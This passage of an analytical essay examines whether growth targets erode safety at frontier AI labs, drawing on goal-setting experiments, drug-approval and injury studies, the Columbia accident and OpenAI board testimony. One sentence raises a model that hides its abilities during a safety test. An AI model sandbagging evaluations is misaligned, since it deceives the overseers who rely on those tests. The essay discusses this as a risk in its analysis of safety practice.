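Gary and colleagues studied stretch goals by having participants run a simulated start-up airline, modelled on the real airline People Express. Participants could not misreport their results because the computer calculated the profit. Each quarter they set aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing spending and the range of services. If the fleet grew faster than they could hire and train staff, service got worse and customers left. Participants repeated the ten-year simulation, and the researchers analysed their third attempt.

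In one study, 134 managers on an executive business course played in teams of two or three, each with a profit target of either $60 million (moderate) or $315 million (stretch). The analysis kept 39 teams. In the other study, 59 students played alone. They had yearly targets and a final target, and earned small bonuses for reaching them. The researchers based the targets on pilot tests in which people had only tried to do their best. They set the moderate targets at the median result and the stretch targets at the level that the top tenth had reached.

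| Profit over ten simulated years ($ million) | Teams, moderate target | Teams, stretch target | Students, moderate target | Students, stretch target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 120 | 144 | 149 | 362 |
| Median | 112 | 6 | 138 | 185 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 113 | 219 | 115 | 527 |

Only 19% of the teams and 13% of the students with a stretch target reached it. The target was set at a level that about one in ten pilot players had reached without one, so it lifted few people to that level, if any. Average profits were higher with a stretch target, but chance could explain the differences in both the averages and the medians. Profits also varied more with a stretch target, and that difference was statistically significant. A few players did extremely well, while most finished far below the target or close to bankruptcy.

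The students also reported how much risk they intended to take. Before the third attempt, those with a stretch target scored 6.24 on average and those with a moderate one scored 4.39. Students with a stretch target also made more abrupt changes, altering decisions by more than 30% from one quarter to the next. The target led them to take more risk even though their commitment to it had fallen from 5.39 to 3.99 on a ten-point scale. Gary and colleagues estimate that they were still aiming for about $438 million, compared with $117 million for the students with moderate targets.

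*Goals Gone Wild* (2009), a critical review of goal setting by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, describes further experiments on risk. Larrick, Heath and Wu found that people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier gambles than people with easier or vaguer ones. In negotiations, they also made larger demands, which destroyed value the two sides could have shared.

A founder might still prefer the wider spread of results. Gary and colleagues accept that a stretch goal may be the only way to succeed in a market where the winner takes nearly everything, and leaders of frontier labs often describe AI as such a market. But the worst result in the simulation was the bankruptcy of an imaginary airline, whereas a lab's failures can also harm outsiders.

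### The dispute over *Goals Gone Wild*

Ordóñez and colleagues compare goal setting to a prescription drug, which works but needs careful dosing and a warning label. The side effects they list include narrow attention, distorted attitudes to risk, cheating, damage to a company's culture and less interest in the work for its own sake. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, two leading advocates of goal setting, answered with *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) quoted and replied to many of their objections the same year in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*. The exchange ended with Latham and Locke's *Science and Ethics* (2009).

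Nobody in the dispute denied that goals can improve performance. Locke and Latham had written that harder goals produce better work as long as people are committed to them, have the ability to meet them and have no conflicting goals. The last condition matters a great deal at a frontier lab, where growth and safety often conflict.

The sharpest exchange was about anecdotes. *Goals Gone Wild* opens with company disasters, one of which closely resembles the worry about AI labs. In the late 1960s, Ford set out to build a car "under 2000 pounds and under $2,000" for sale in 1970. Ordóñez and colleagues write that managers signed off on safety checks nobody had performed, and that the resulting car, the Pinto, could catch fire when hit. Locke and Latham objected that the case against goals consisted largely of such stories. Ordóñez and colleagues replied that they had also cited experiments, and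 that a story can justify further research without proving anything. They added the example of General Motors, whose executives wore pins with the number 29 while trying to win 29% of the American market with offers that lost money.

Locke and Latham were wrong if they meant that no experimental evidence existed, but they were right that the stories are weak evidence. Ford, for example, was losing customers to foreign makers of small cars, so competition might have produced the same rush without a weight or price target.

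Another disagreement was about how often goals lead to cheating. Locke and Latham accepted the result of the word-puzzle experiment but asked, "is this a typical finding?" The critics agreed that it wasn't, but said this was because most goal-setting experiments gave nobody a chance to cheat. Later research favours the critics, though only moderately, given Keith's result. But the critics overstated their case. In *Goals Gone Wild* they insist that "the point cannot be overstated: goal setting motivates unethical behavior", even though they describe the word-puzzle experiment as one of the few to have looked for a direct link.

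The two sides also disagreed about whether simple precautions work. Locke and Latham pointed out that they had been among the first to warn about the dangers of goals. Their list of ten pitfalls included remedies such as control systems, an ethical example from the chief executive and dismissal of offenders. The critics called most of these remedies untested. For complex work, Locke and Latham also recommended learning goals, where people aim to discover a method instead of reaching a number. The critics doubted that managers would know when to use one or how to set it. Ten years later, *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) found that learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance. This supports using learning goals, although managers might still find it hard to use them well.

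Both sides accepted that goals have benefits and dangers, and much of the remaining disagreement was about which deserved more attention while the evidence was incomplete. Locke and Latham accused the critics of wanting goals "only in the narrowest of circumstances". The critics said this was out of context, because they had been describing someone else's advice. But they had called their own approach consistent with that advice, and they now said it might possibly be true. Locke and Latham also complained that *Goals Gone Wild* contained no new experiments, which has no bearing on whether its claims are true.

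### How far the findings apply to AI companies

The word-puzzle result applies best where a team measures its own success and nobody else checks. A product team deciding whether an AI agent "completed" enough tasks to reach a published goal faces much the same choice as a student deciding whether to count a doubtful ninth word. A tester under pressure to launch might likewise pass a borderline result. Schweitzer and colleagues warn that goals may not increase cheating much where other people can see the work and hold someone responsible. Several people usually handle the results of a major safety test, which should make false reporting riskier. But colleagues can check a number more easily than they can judge whether the test was hard enough.

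Most safety decisions involve no false statement. A student who claimed nine words could usually tell whether the claim was true, but a lab that shortens a test may not know whether it has missed anything. The airline simulation is closer to the lab's situation because players had to make decisions without knowing their full consequences. It is also the only one of these experiments in which groups made the decisions. The stretch target roughly doubled the spread of results among the teams and more than quadrupled it among students playing alone. Gary and colleagues suggest that groups' greater caution may explain part of the difference, although the two studies differed in other ways too.

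The stakes are far larger at an AI company than in these experiments, but it isn't clear whether that makes people more or less likely to cheat. An employee whose shares may be worth millions has more reason to cheat than a student who can earn $14, but also more to lose if caught. Both experiments used goals that about one person in ten could already reach, unlike Google's target of a thousandfold increase in computing capacity. Employees may also care more about a goal they chose to work towards than students care about one a stranger gave them an hour earlier.

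None of the experiments on cheating gave people safety work to neglect. Two older experiments described in *Goals Gone Wild* come closer to testing that kind of neglect, and they fit the theory that rewarding one task draws effort away from another. Staw and Boettger asked students to proofread a paragraph with grammar and content mistakes. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given a specific goal to correct only one kind. Gilliland and Landis gave people a stock-picking task with goals for both quantity and quality. When both goals were difficult, people sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal.

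The stock-picking result raises doubts about whether a lab can balance an extreme growth target with an equally ambitious safety target. The growth and safety teams might both be given hard goals, but user numbers arrive every day, while the quality of a safety test may stay uncertain for months.

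## Evidence from other industries: injuries, drug approvals, recalls and the Columbia accident

Outside the laboratory, researchers can study whether people neglect real safety work. But nobody assigns the targets at random, so researchers have to argue that the target itself caused the difference, not something that accompanied it. The targets in these studies are also modest compared with those at frontier AI companies. One is a profit forecast that a company can beat by a penny, and another is a target date for a regulator to finish reviewing a drug.

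### Injuries at firms that just meet profit forecasts

Stock-market analysts forecast what large companies will earn, and investors punish companies that fall short. When eBay missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, its share price fell 22%. The example comes from *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), in which accounting professors Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel summarise their research. A manager who expects to fall just short can close the gap by spending less on training and supervision, or by getting people to work faster.

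Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts leads to more worker injuries. They matched government injury records for individual workplaces with the profits of the companies that owned them. They then compared firms that met or barely beat their forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. According to Metroforensics (2017), the sample covered 35,350 yearly records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011 and excluded financial firms and regulated industries.

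The injury rate was roughly 12% higher at the firms that had only just met their financial benchmarks. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* puts the rate at about one worker in 24, compared with one in 27. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is about 46 more injuries a year.

Firms that just reached their forecasts had more injuries than firms that missed them or beat them comfortably, so the pattern can't be explained by successful firms being busier or struggling firms neglecting safety. Among the firms that just reached their forecasts, injuries were also higher where employees produced more and where managers had cut discretionary spending, which are the two shortcuts one would expect managers to take to reach a target.

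The main weakness is that something else about a firm in a given year could explain both the narrowly met forecast and the injuries. For example, a new, hard-driving manager might just meet the forecast and also run a more dangerous factory. Some firms also land just above a forecast by luck, while others cut corners and still miss. The comparison puts both kinds of firm in the wrong group, so the effect on firms that cut corners to reach the target may be larger than 12%.

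Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link in three settings: industries with strong unions, states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and firms with many government contracts. Governments often restrict bids from companies with poor safety records. Managers in all three settings have more reason to think about injuries. This suggests that pressure to reach a target harms safety less when others penalize companies for neglecting it.

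### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund its reviews, and in return the agency promises to decide 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline for most drugs was 12 months at first and 10 months from 1997, while for urgent drugs it is six months. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

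In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14% of drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if the FDA later gave it a "black box" warning, its most serious label warning, or if it left the market for safety reasons.

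The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published a correction. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many too, and he released the raw data. The corrected percentages correspond to only about 13 and 11 drugs respectively, so a few errors can change the ratio noticeably, but they would not easily remove the difference. If four more of the 226 drugs had turned out to be unsafe, their rate would still have been less than half the rate near the deadline.

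*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the work and also examined when approvals happened. Before the law, the FDA did not approve unusually many drugs at 10 or 12 months. Once the 12-month deadline applied, approvals clustered in the twelfth month, and when the deadline moved to 10 months, the cluster moved to the tenth. This shift is strong evidence that the deadline changed what reviewers did, because it is hard to think of another cause that would have moved by the same two months. For urgent drugs still under review, the chance of approval in the sixth month was about eight times as high as in the fourth.

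The evidence on safety is less direct. Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the number of earlier drugs for it, the urgency of the application and the company's experience. But these measures cannot fully capture how difficult a drug is to review, and a difficult drug may both take all the available time and be more dangerous.

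They suspect that the damage happens late in a review, when officials discuss warnings, doses and how to manage a drug's risks. An agency that misses its deadline faces a quick and certain penalty and could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees, while the damage to its reputation from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts the same imbalance between work that an employer can measure and work that it can't.

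Two other papers cast doubt on the connection with safety. The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli co-wrote both, along with the agency's published reply to Carpenter. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. That result doesn't contradict Carpenter's, because the law also funded more reviewers, who may have improved the average review while the deadline made some reviews worse. The same could happen at a growing AI lab if revenue pays for a larger safety team that then has less time for each model.

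Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that reviewers probably could not have predicted most later safety problems from the data they had. If so, more time would not have helped. However, they examined information that is easy to quantify, and a hurried reviewer might neglect something harder to measure, such as the discussion of a warning label. Their conclusion also does not explain why problems would be more common in drugs approved just before a deadline, unless those drugs were riskier to begin with.

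### Rushing in December without a deadline

Regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals rise sharply in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. The sample included 3,312 American approvals and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounted for 18.64% of the total, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year.

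None of the agencies had a formal quota for approvals by December, and the FDA's own reporting year ends in September. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals rose before Lunar New Year, but neither holiday had that effect elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues infer that officials were finishing pending work before a natural break.

They measured safety by counting reports of harmful side effects in America and Europe. The estimates below are converted from their published coefficients and compare drugs for similar diseases approved in the same year.

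| Additional reports of side effects | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved in December | 23% | 18% |
| Drugs approved in the last days of a month | 24% | 8% |

The American figure for December and the European one for month-ends are only weakly significant, so those two are more likely than the others to be due to chance. In years when December had an unusually large share of approvals, the drugs approved that month had more reports of side effects, which fits the idea that a heavier workload makes reviews worse.

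Cohen and colleagues tested other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and drug companies did not appear to time risky applications to come due in December. A popular drug collects more side-effect reports because more people take it, but the American results held when the researchers adjusted for sales and use. The main weakness is that nobody observed the officials' reasons for approving the drugs. A report of a side effect also doesn't prove that the drug caused it.

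Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed drug reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. For the lower figure, they multiplied 77 December approvals by about 1,200 adverse-event reports for each drug and took 20% of the result, which is about 18,500 additional reports. Roughly 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths. The calculation assumes that rushing caused all the additional reports and that the drugs caused the deaths. It also leaves out patients whom an earlier approval helped.

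A hurried official could reject drugs as quickly as approve them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials lean towards approval because the public counts approvals and nobody sees the harm that rejections prevent. Similarly, everyone can see an AI lab's launch, but it is hard to prove that a cancelled launch would have hurt anybody.

### Stock options, recalls and founders

A stock option gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Suppose that price and the share's current value are both $100, and a risky project has an even chance of moving the share to $150 or $50. An ordinary shareholder gains nothing on average, but an option holder gains $50 if the project works and loses nothing if it fails, an average gain of $25. Gilroy (2015) explains in an article for the University of Notre Dame that boards grant options partly to offset the caution of chief executives,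 who could lose their income, reputation and job if a bold project failed.

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, argued that stock options can make chief executives careless about product safety. According to Public Citizen, they studied two industries that the FDA regulates closely and included companies with at least $10 million in sales and assets. They calculated the share of each chief executive's pay that came from options over two years, then looked for product recalls in the following year. Companies whose chief executives got a larger share of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall and had more recalls.

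Wowak and colleagues also report that the link between options and recalls was weaker when the chief executive was the founder or had been in the job for a long time. This counts against the idea that founders are the people most likely to sacrifice safety when the rewards for growth are high. A founder who has spent decades building a company may want to protect its name. Or a founder may already own so much of the company, or be so ambitious, that options add little to an existing appetite for risk. The weaker link therefore doesn't mean that founders have fewer recalls.

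Recalls are also an imperfect measure of carelessness, because a company that investigates complaints thoroughly may recall a product that a less careful rival would leave on sale. And stock options reward a higher share price, not reaching a particular number of users by a particular date. The result therefore doesn't test the effect of the targets founders set, though it is a useful warning against blaming their personalities.

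### The space shuttle and 19 February 2004

Statistical studies can connect a target with an outcome, but they don't show how anyone made the decision. Accident investigators can find out who knew about a danger, what they decided and what reasons they gave. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Investigators reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted over 200 formal interviews, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary*.

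The physical cause of the Columbia accident was a piece of insulating foam that fell off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) also examines the influence of a launch date more than a year after the flight. NASA planned to launch Node 2, the section that would complete the International Space Station's American core, on 19 February 2004. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA feared losing the support of the White House and Congress if it missed the date.

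Managers considered the date realistic when it came out of a planning exercise in 2001. Delays then used up the spare time, but the date didn't change. By late summer 2002, meeting it required ten launches in less than 16 months, and employees thought that was impossible. The deadline had become close to a stretch goal, although nobody had decided to set one.

The heads of the shuttle and station programmes briefed NASA's administrator every month, and more than half of their slides typically concerned the days to spare before the Node 2 launch. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch. To win back time, managers authorised work over the winter holidays, cut back some testing of the station section and had staff do more tasks in parallel. Few records from any industry connect a target with a safety decision as directly as a chart that the shuttle's programme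 manager showed the administrator in December 2002. The chart showed the state of the schedule, and the measures on it included reduced requirements for structural inspections.

Senior managers did not recognise this as pressure. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as saying that "every manager – to a person" had denied any schedule pressure, while workers had unanimously reported a lot of it. The board concluded that the evidence supported the workers. This is a reason to be cautious when an AI lab's leaders say, perhaps sincerely, that a launch date did not affect testing.

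### What managers decided about the foam

NASA's design rules allowed almost no debris to hit the shuttle, yet debris hit it on every flight. On 7 October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a block of foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off the external tank and damaged one of the booster rockets. The group that reviewed launch photographs asked managers to classify the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required engineers to solve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier loss they knew of from that part of the tank this way.

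This time they refused, and instead asked the tank engineers to find the cause by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November. They later moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight, so NASA planned to launch twice before it would have an explanation.

At the review for the first of those launches, the tank manager argued that foam had not endangered a shuttle in 112 flights. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same place again. The board later found that foam had come off there on about 10% of the flights with pictures clear enough to tell. The safety office had left out several known losses and included the opposite side of the tank, where foam had never come off.

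If managers had delayed the November launch beyond early December, the crew on the space station would have exceeded its 180-day limit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. The board wrote that the schedule "also appears to have influenced their decision". When foam struck Columbia in January, managers chose not to ask for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. The board attributed the decisions managers made during that flight to the need to stay on schedule and to their belief that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle.

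That belief long predated the Node 2 launch date. NASA had formally accepted foam damage as a flight risk in 1992, nine years before anyone planned the launch. Without the date, managers might still have let Columbia fly, though they would have had less reason to refuse the anomaly classification. The inquiry also covers only one disaster, and the November flight landed safely under the same schedule pressure. Finding such pressure before an accident doesn't show how often it does no harm. The board itself noted that aggressive schedules are often a sign of a healthy organisation.

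### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in a study of the 1986 Challenger shuttle disaster. The term means that people come to accept events that are not supposed to happen. The first time a part exceeds its safety limits, engineers are alarmed. If nothing terrible follows, they treat the next case as familiar, and eventually the familiar range becomes the working standard. NASA came to describe foam strikes as "in-family", meaning within its experience, and to treat them mainly as a repair job between flights.

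Rasmussen's model of drift describes the pressures that push people towards an accident, and Vaughan's idea explains why the drift doesn't alarm them. A deadline can speed up the drift because it gives people a reason to want the reassuring interpretation. Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, wrote that under pressure to keep to a launch schedule, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments, the criteria are altered". People who change the rules in this way can follow them throughout and still end up less safe.

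The error is partly statistical. Suppose foam had a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight. The chance of completing 112 flights without losing a shuttle to foam would be 0.99^112, or about 32%. The clean record on foam was therefore compatible with a risk that no one would have accepted. An AI lab has far less experience to rely on. If a shorter test let through a 1% chance of disaster with each release, the lab would still have about a 90% chance of completing ten releases without one.

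### Do these comparisons hold for AI?

Researchers can detect differences of 12% or 20% in other industries because they have many failures to count. Roughly one worker in 25 was hurt each year in the firms that Caskey and Ozel studied, and regulators collect thousands of reports about a single drug. Serious harms from AI models are rarer or harder to trace to one release, and each new model differs from the one before, so a similar effect at an AI company could exist without anyone being able to measure it.

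Most of these industries also have an outside regulator, whereas frontier labs largely decide for themselves whether a model is ready. Targets might therefore have a stronger effect at labs, since Caskey and Ozel found a weaker effect where unions, compensation costs or government customers discouraged firms from compromising safety. But in the drug studies the regulator itself rushed, so outside testers with a fixed number of days before a launch could do the same. The shuttle is closer to AI, because NASA certified its own flights and had only 113 of them to learn from.

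Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI developers should learn from earlier disasters instead of treating their technology as wholly new. (AUC is a common measure of model performance.) They draw on safety science, which studies how people, machines and incentives interact, and point out that an accident can happen even when every component works as designed. A model that passes its safety tests may therefore still be part of a dangerous system. They believe that conditions for disaster, including constant rush, reluctance to hear bad news and rewards for adding features, are common in the technology industry.

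Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many of the safety activities for a new subsystem on its 737 MAX airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. An AI lab would make a similar mistake if it relied on an older model's safety tests for a new model that had more tools or more freedom to act.

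Kroll and colleagues make a good case that the same hazards exist in AI companies, but their method can't show how much difference a growth target makes. This is because they start from disasters and look for what went wrong, whereas many organisations with rushed staff and poor incentives never have a disaster. They also reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and concentrate on how people build and use it. Their lessons apply most clearly to products such as chatbots and medical software. It is less clear how well they apply to a model that hides its abilities during a test, because foam and drugs don't change when they are inspected.

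An AI company can withdraw a model within hours if the model runs on the company's own computers, whereas NASA could not call back a shuttle after launch. This makes a hasty release less harmful when the damage builds up slowly and someone is watching for it. Withdrawing the model helps little if the damage is sudden or if other people already have copies.

Cohen and colleagues propose that a regulator hold back the drugs it approves in a busy period and check them again in early January, once the pressure has passed. A lab could adapt this by declaring a model finished on the target date but waiting two weeks to release it, and having it reviewed again in that time by people whose pay and standing don't depend on the launch. The team would still meet its target, so it would have less reason to shorten the tests. The remedy would fail if leaders counted only the public release as success,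 because the pressure would then move to the second review.

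## Board records and court testimony on who controls OpenAI

A second review before a launch helps only if the reviewers can stop the launch. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and its outside directors owned no shares in the company. The board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but he had his job back within five days. A law firm, several journalists and the lawyers in Elon Musk's lawsuit have since gathered memos, messages and sworn testimony about the conflict, making it one of the most thoroughly documented disputes inside a frontier lab.

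### Why the board dismissed Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, whose investors could earn only a limited return. By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were outside directors.

Sutskever gave the outside directors the fourth vote they needed. He testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence against Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Under oath in a pretrial deposition in October 2025, he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he got after several directors left. At the outside directors' request, he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of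 a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it to them as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down.

*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the board's public statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave no examples. Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley testified that directors doubted what Altman told them and that senior leaders had also brought them concerns (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). One of those leaders was Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes her worry about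 Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another".

The witnesses all described a complaint about honesty and oversight. None of them gave the speed of OpenAI's growth as the reason for the dismissal.

### What the court decided

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich its insiders. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, both men removed, and OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company reversed.

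On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The case ended before jurors could consider the merits, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains, so the verdict leaves open whether Altman misled the board. Musk then announced an appeal, The Decoder (2026) reports.

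The trial is useful evidence mainly because people had to answer questions under oath, but many of them had something to gain or lose. Musk owns a competing lab, and OpenAI argued that his lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a rival. Altman testified that Musk had once sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Murati and Sutskever have both started AI companies. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, and its value had grown since he left. That gave him a reason to protect the company, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible.

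### Did releases bypass the safety board?

Most of the complaints about Altman are about how he managed people, but a few directly concern safety decisions because they involve who knew about a release and whether it had the necessary approval.

Toner, a director when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, testified that the board learned of the launch from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to the Daily Journal. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also sat on the board, so she must have meant that nobody told the outside directors.

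Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, answered Toner in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Their reply explains why executives might not have thought the launch worth reporting, but it doesn't contradict Toner. If executives expected a minor research release, a growth target is also unlikely to be the reason they didn't tell the board.

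The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, concerns a required approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. According to Dupré, she answered "no" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth.

Sutskever's memo contains the same accusation, under a heading on Altman lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. Sutskever said in his deposition that he got the information from Murati and had not spoken to Kwon, so the memo is not an independent second source. Most or all of its screenshots also came from her. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him, he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the joint board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He added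 that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Murati's account is firsthand evidence of what Altman told her, but it doesn't establish whether the model skipped the review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended at the trial that Altman had released the model without a review. He asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, to assume that this was true. According to The Mendocino Voice, Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model later proved safe. Schizer's opinion is about how directors should respond, so it adds no evidence about what happened.

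Those involved may have honestly disagreed about whether a new version of an existing model needed a full review. But the Boeing 737 MAX accidents show the danger of letting a company decide that alone. The joint board existed to decide such cases. If Altman misstated the lawyers' advice, he weakened that check even if the model was harmless.

The journalist Keach Hagey reported two more claims in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. According to Hagey, Altman told directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India around the same time without the joint board's approval, and that the outside directors found out only when an employee mentioned it to one of them. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian test had used an OpenAI model.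 In June 2024, it told *The New York Times* that the test had included an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board had approved it only afterwards.

Microsoft's admission makes the Indian test the best-supported case of a release without the required approval. It also has the weakest link to Altman's ambitions, because Microsoft ran the test. The complaint against OpenAI's management is that it failed to tell the directors about it. The joint board's records would show whether it approved the three changes to GPT-4, but neither company has published those records.

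### The law firm's review

After Altman's return, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between Altman and the board. They found that worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products had not caused it, and neither had the speed of its work, its finances, or what it told investors, customers and partners.

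This is the most important evidence against the popular account that cautious directors tried to stop a reckless founder, and it fits what Toner and McCauley later said under oath. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons, so the complaint about candour does not seem to have been a cover for another motive.

The review is open to doubt because the committee that commissioned it belonged to a board created by the agreement that restored Altman, and because OpenAI released only a summary of the report. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

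Even if the summary is entirely accurate, safety may have mattered more than it suggests. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he told them about a safety approval without thinking the model itself was dangerous. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". According to 97.9 WEVE, Sutskever told the court that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal". He counted building safe AGI (AI with general abilities at or above human level) among those goals.

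WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but criticised it for moving too quickly to hold a full inquiry, warning none of the important people affected and giving Altman no chance to respond. The firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. He had not followed up on much of his own evidence either. His memo suggested people the board might speak to, but he knew of no interviews with them. When the lawyer questioning him asked why he had not talked to several of those people himself, he replied that it had not occurred to him.

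### Why the board had to take him back

Altman had no block of founder's votes like the one Anthropic's co-founders hold. He still won against the board because it could fire him but could not make employees stay, and a lab is worth very little without its researchers.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. The board had made Murati interim chief executive, but she worked to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Murati was the first to sign the letter, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a magazine article based on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Sutskever also signed, although he had personally told Altman of the dismissal.

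Employees had reasons beyond money to support Altman. They had seen a popular leader lose his job without a public explanation, and many sincerely thought that OpenAI would do more good if it stayed together. Their support does not show that they rejected the board's complaint, since people can want a leader back and still believe the accusations against him. Murati, who had raised concerns about Altman's leadership herself, said in June 2026 that the company would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly.

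Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, and investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy some of it at a valuation of about $86 billion. For many employees, the sale was their first chance to turn large paper gains into cash. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and his return was the clearest way to save it. An employee who expected to sell shares for $2 million might find them worth almost nothing if many colleagues left, so each new signature gave those who hadn't signed another reason to do so. Few employees had to explain their motives under oath, though Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own equity.

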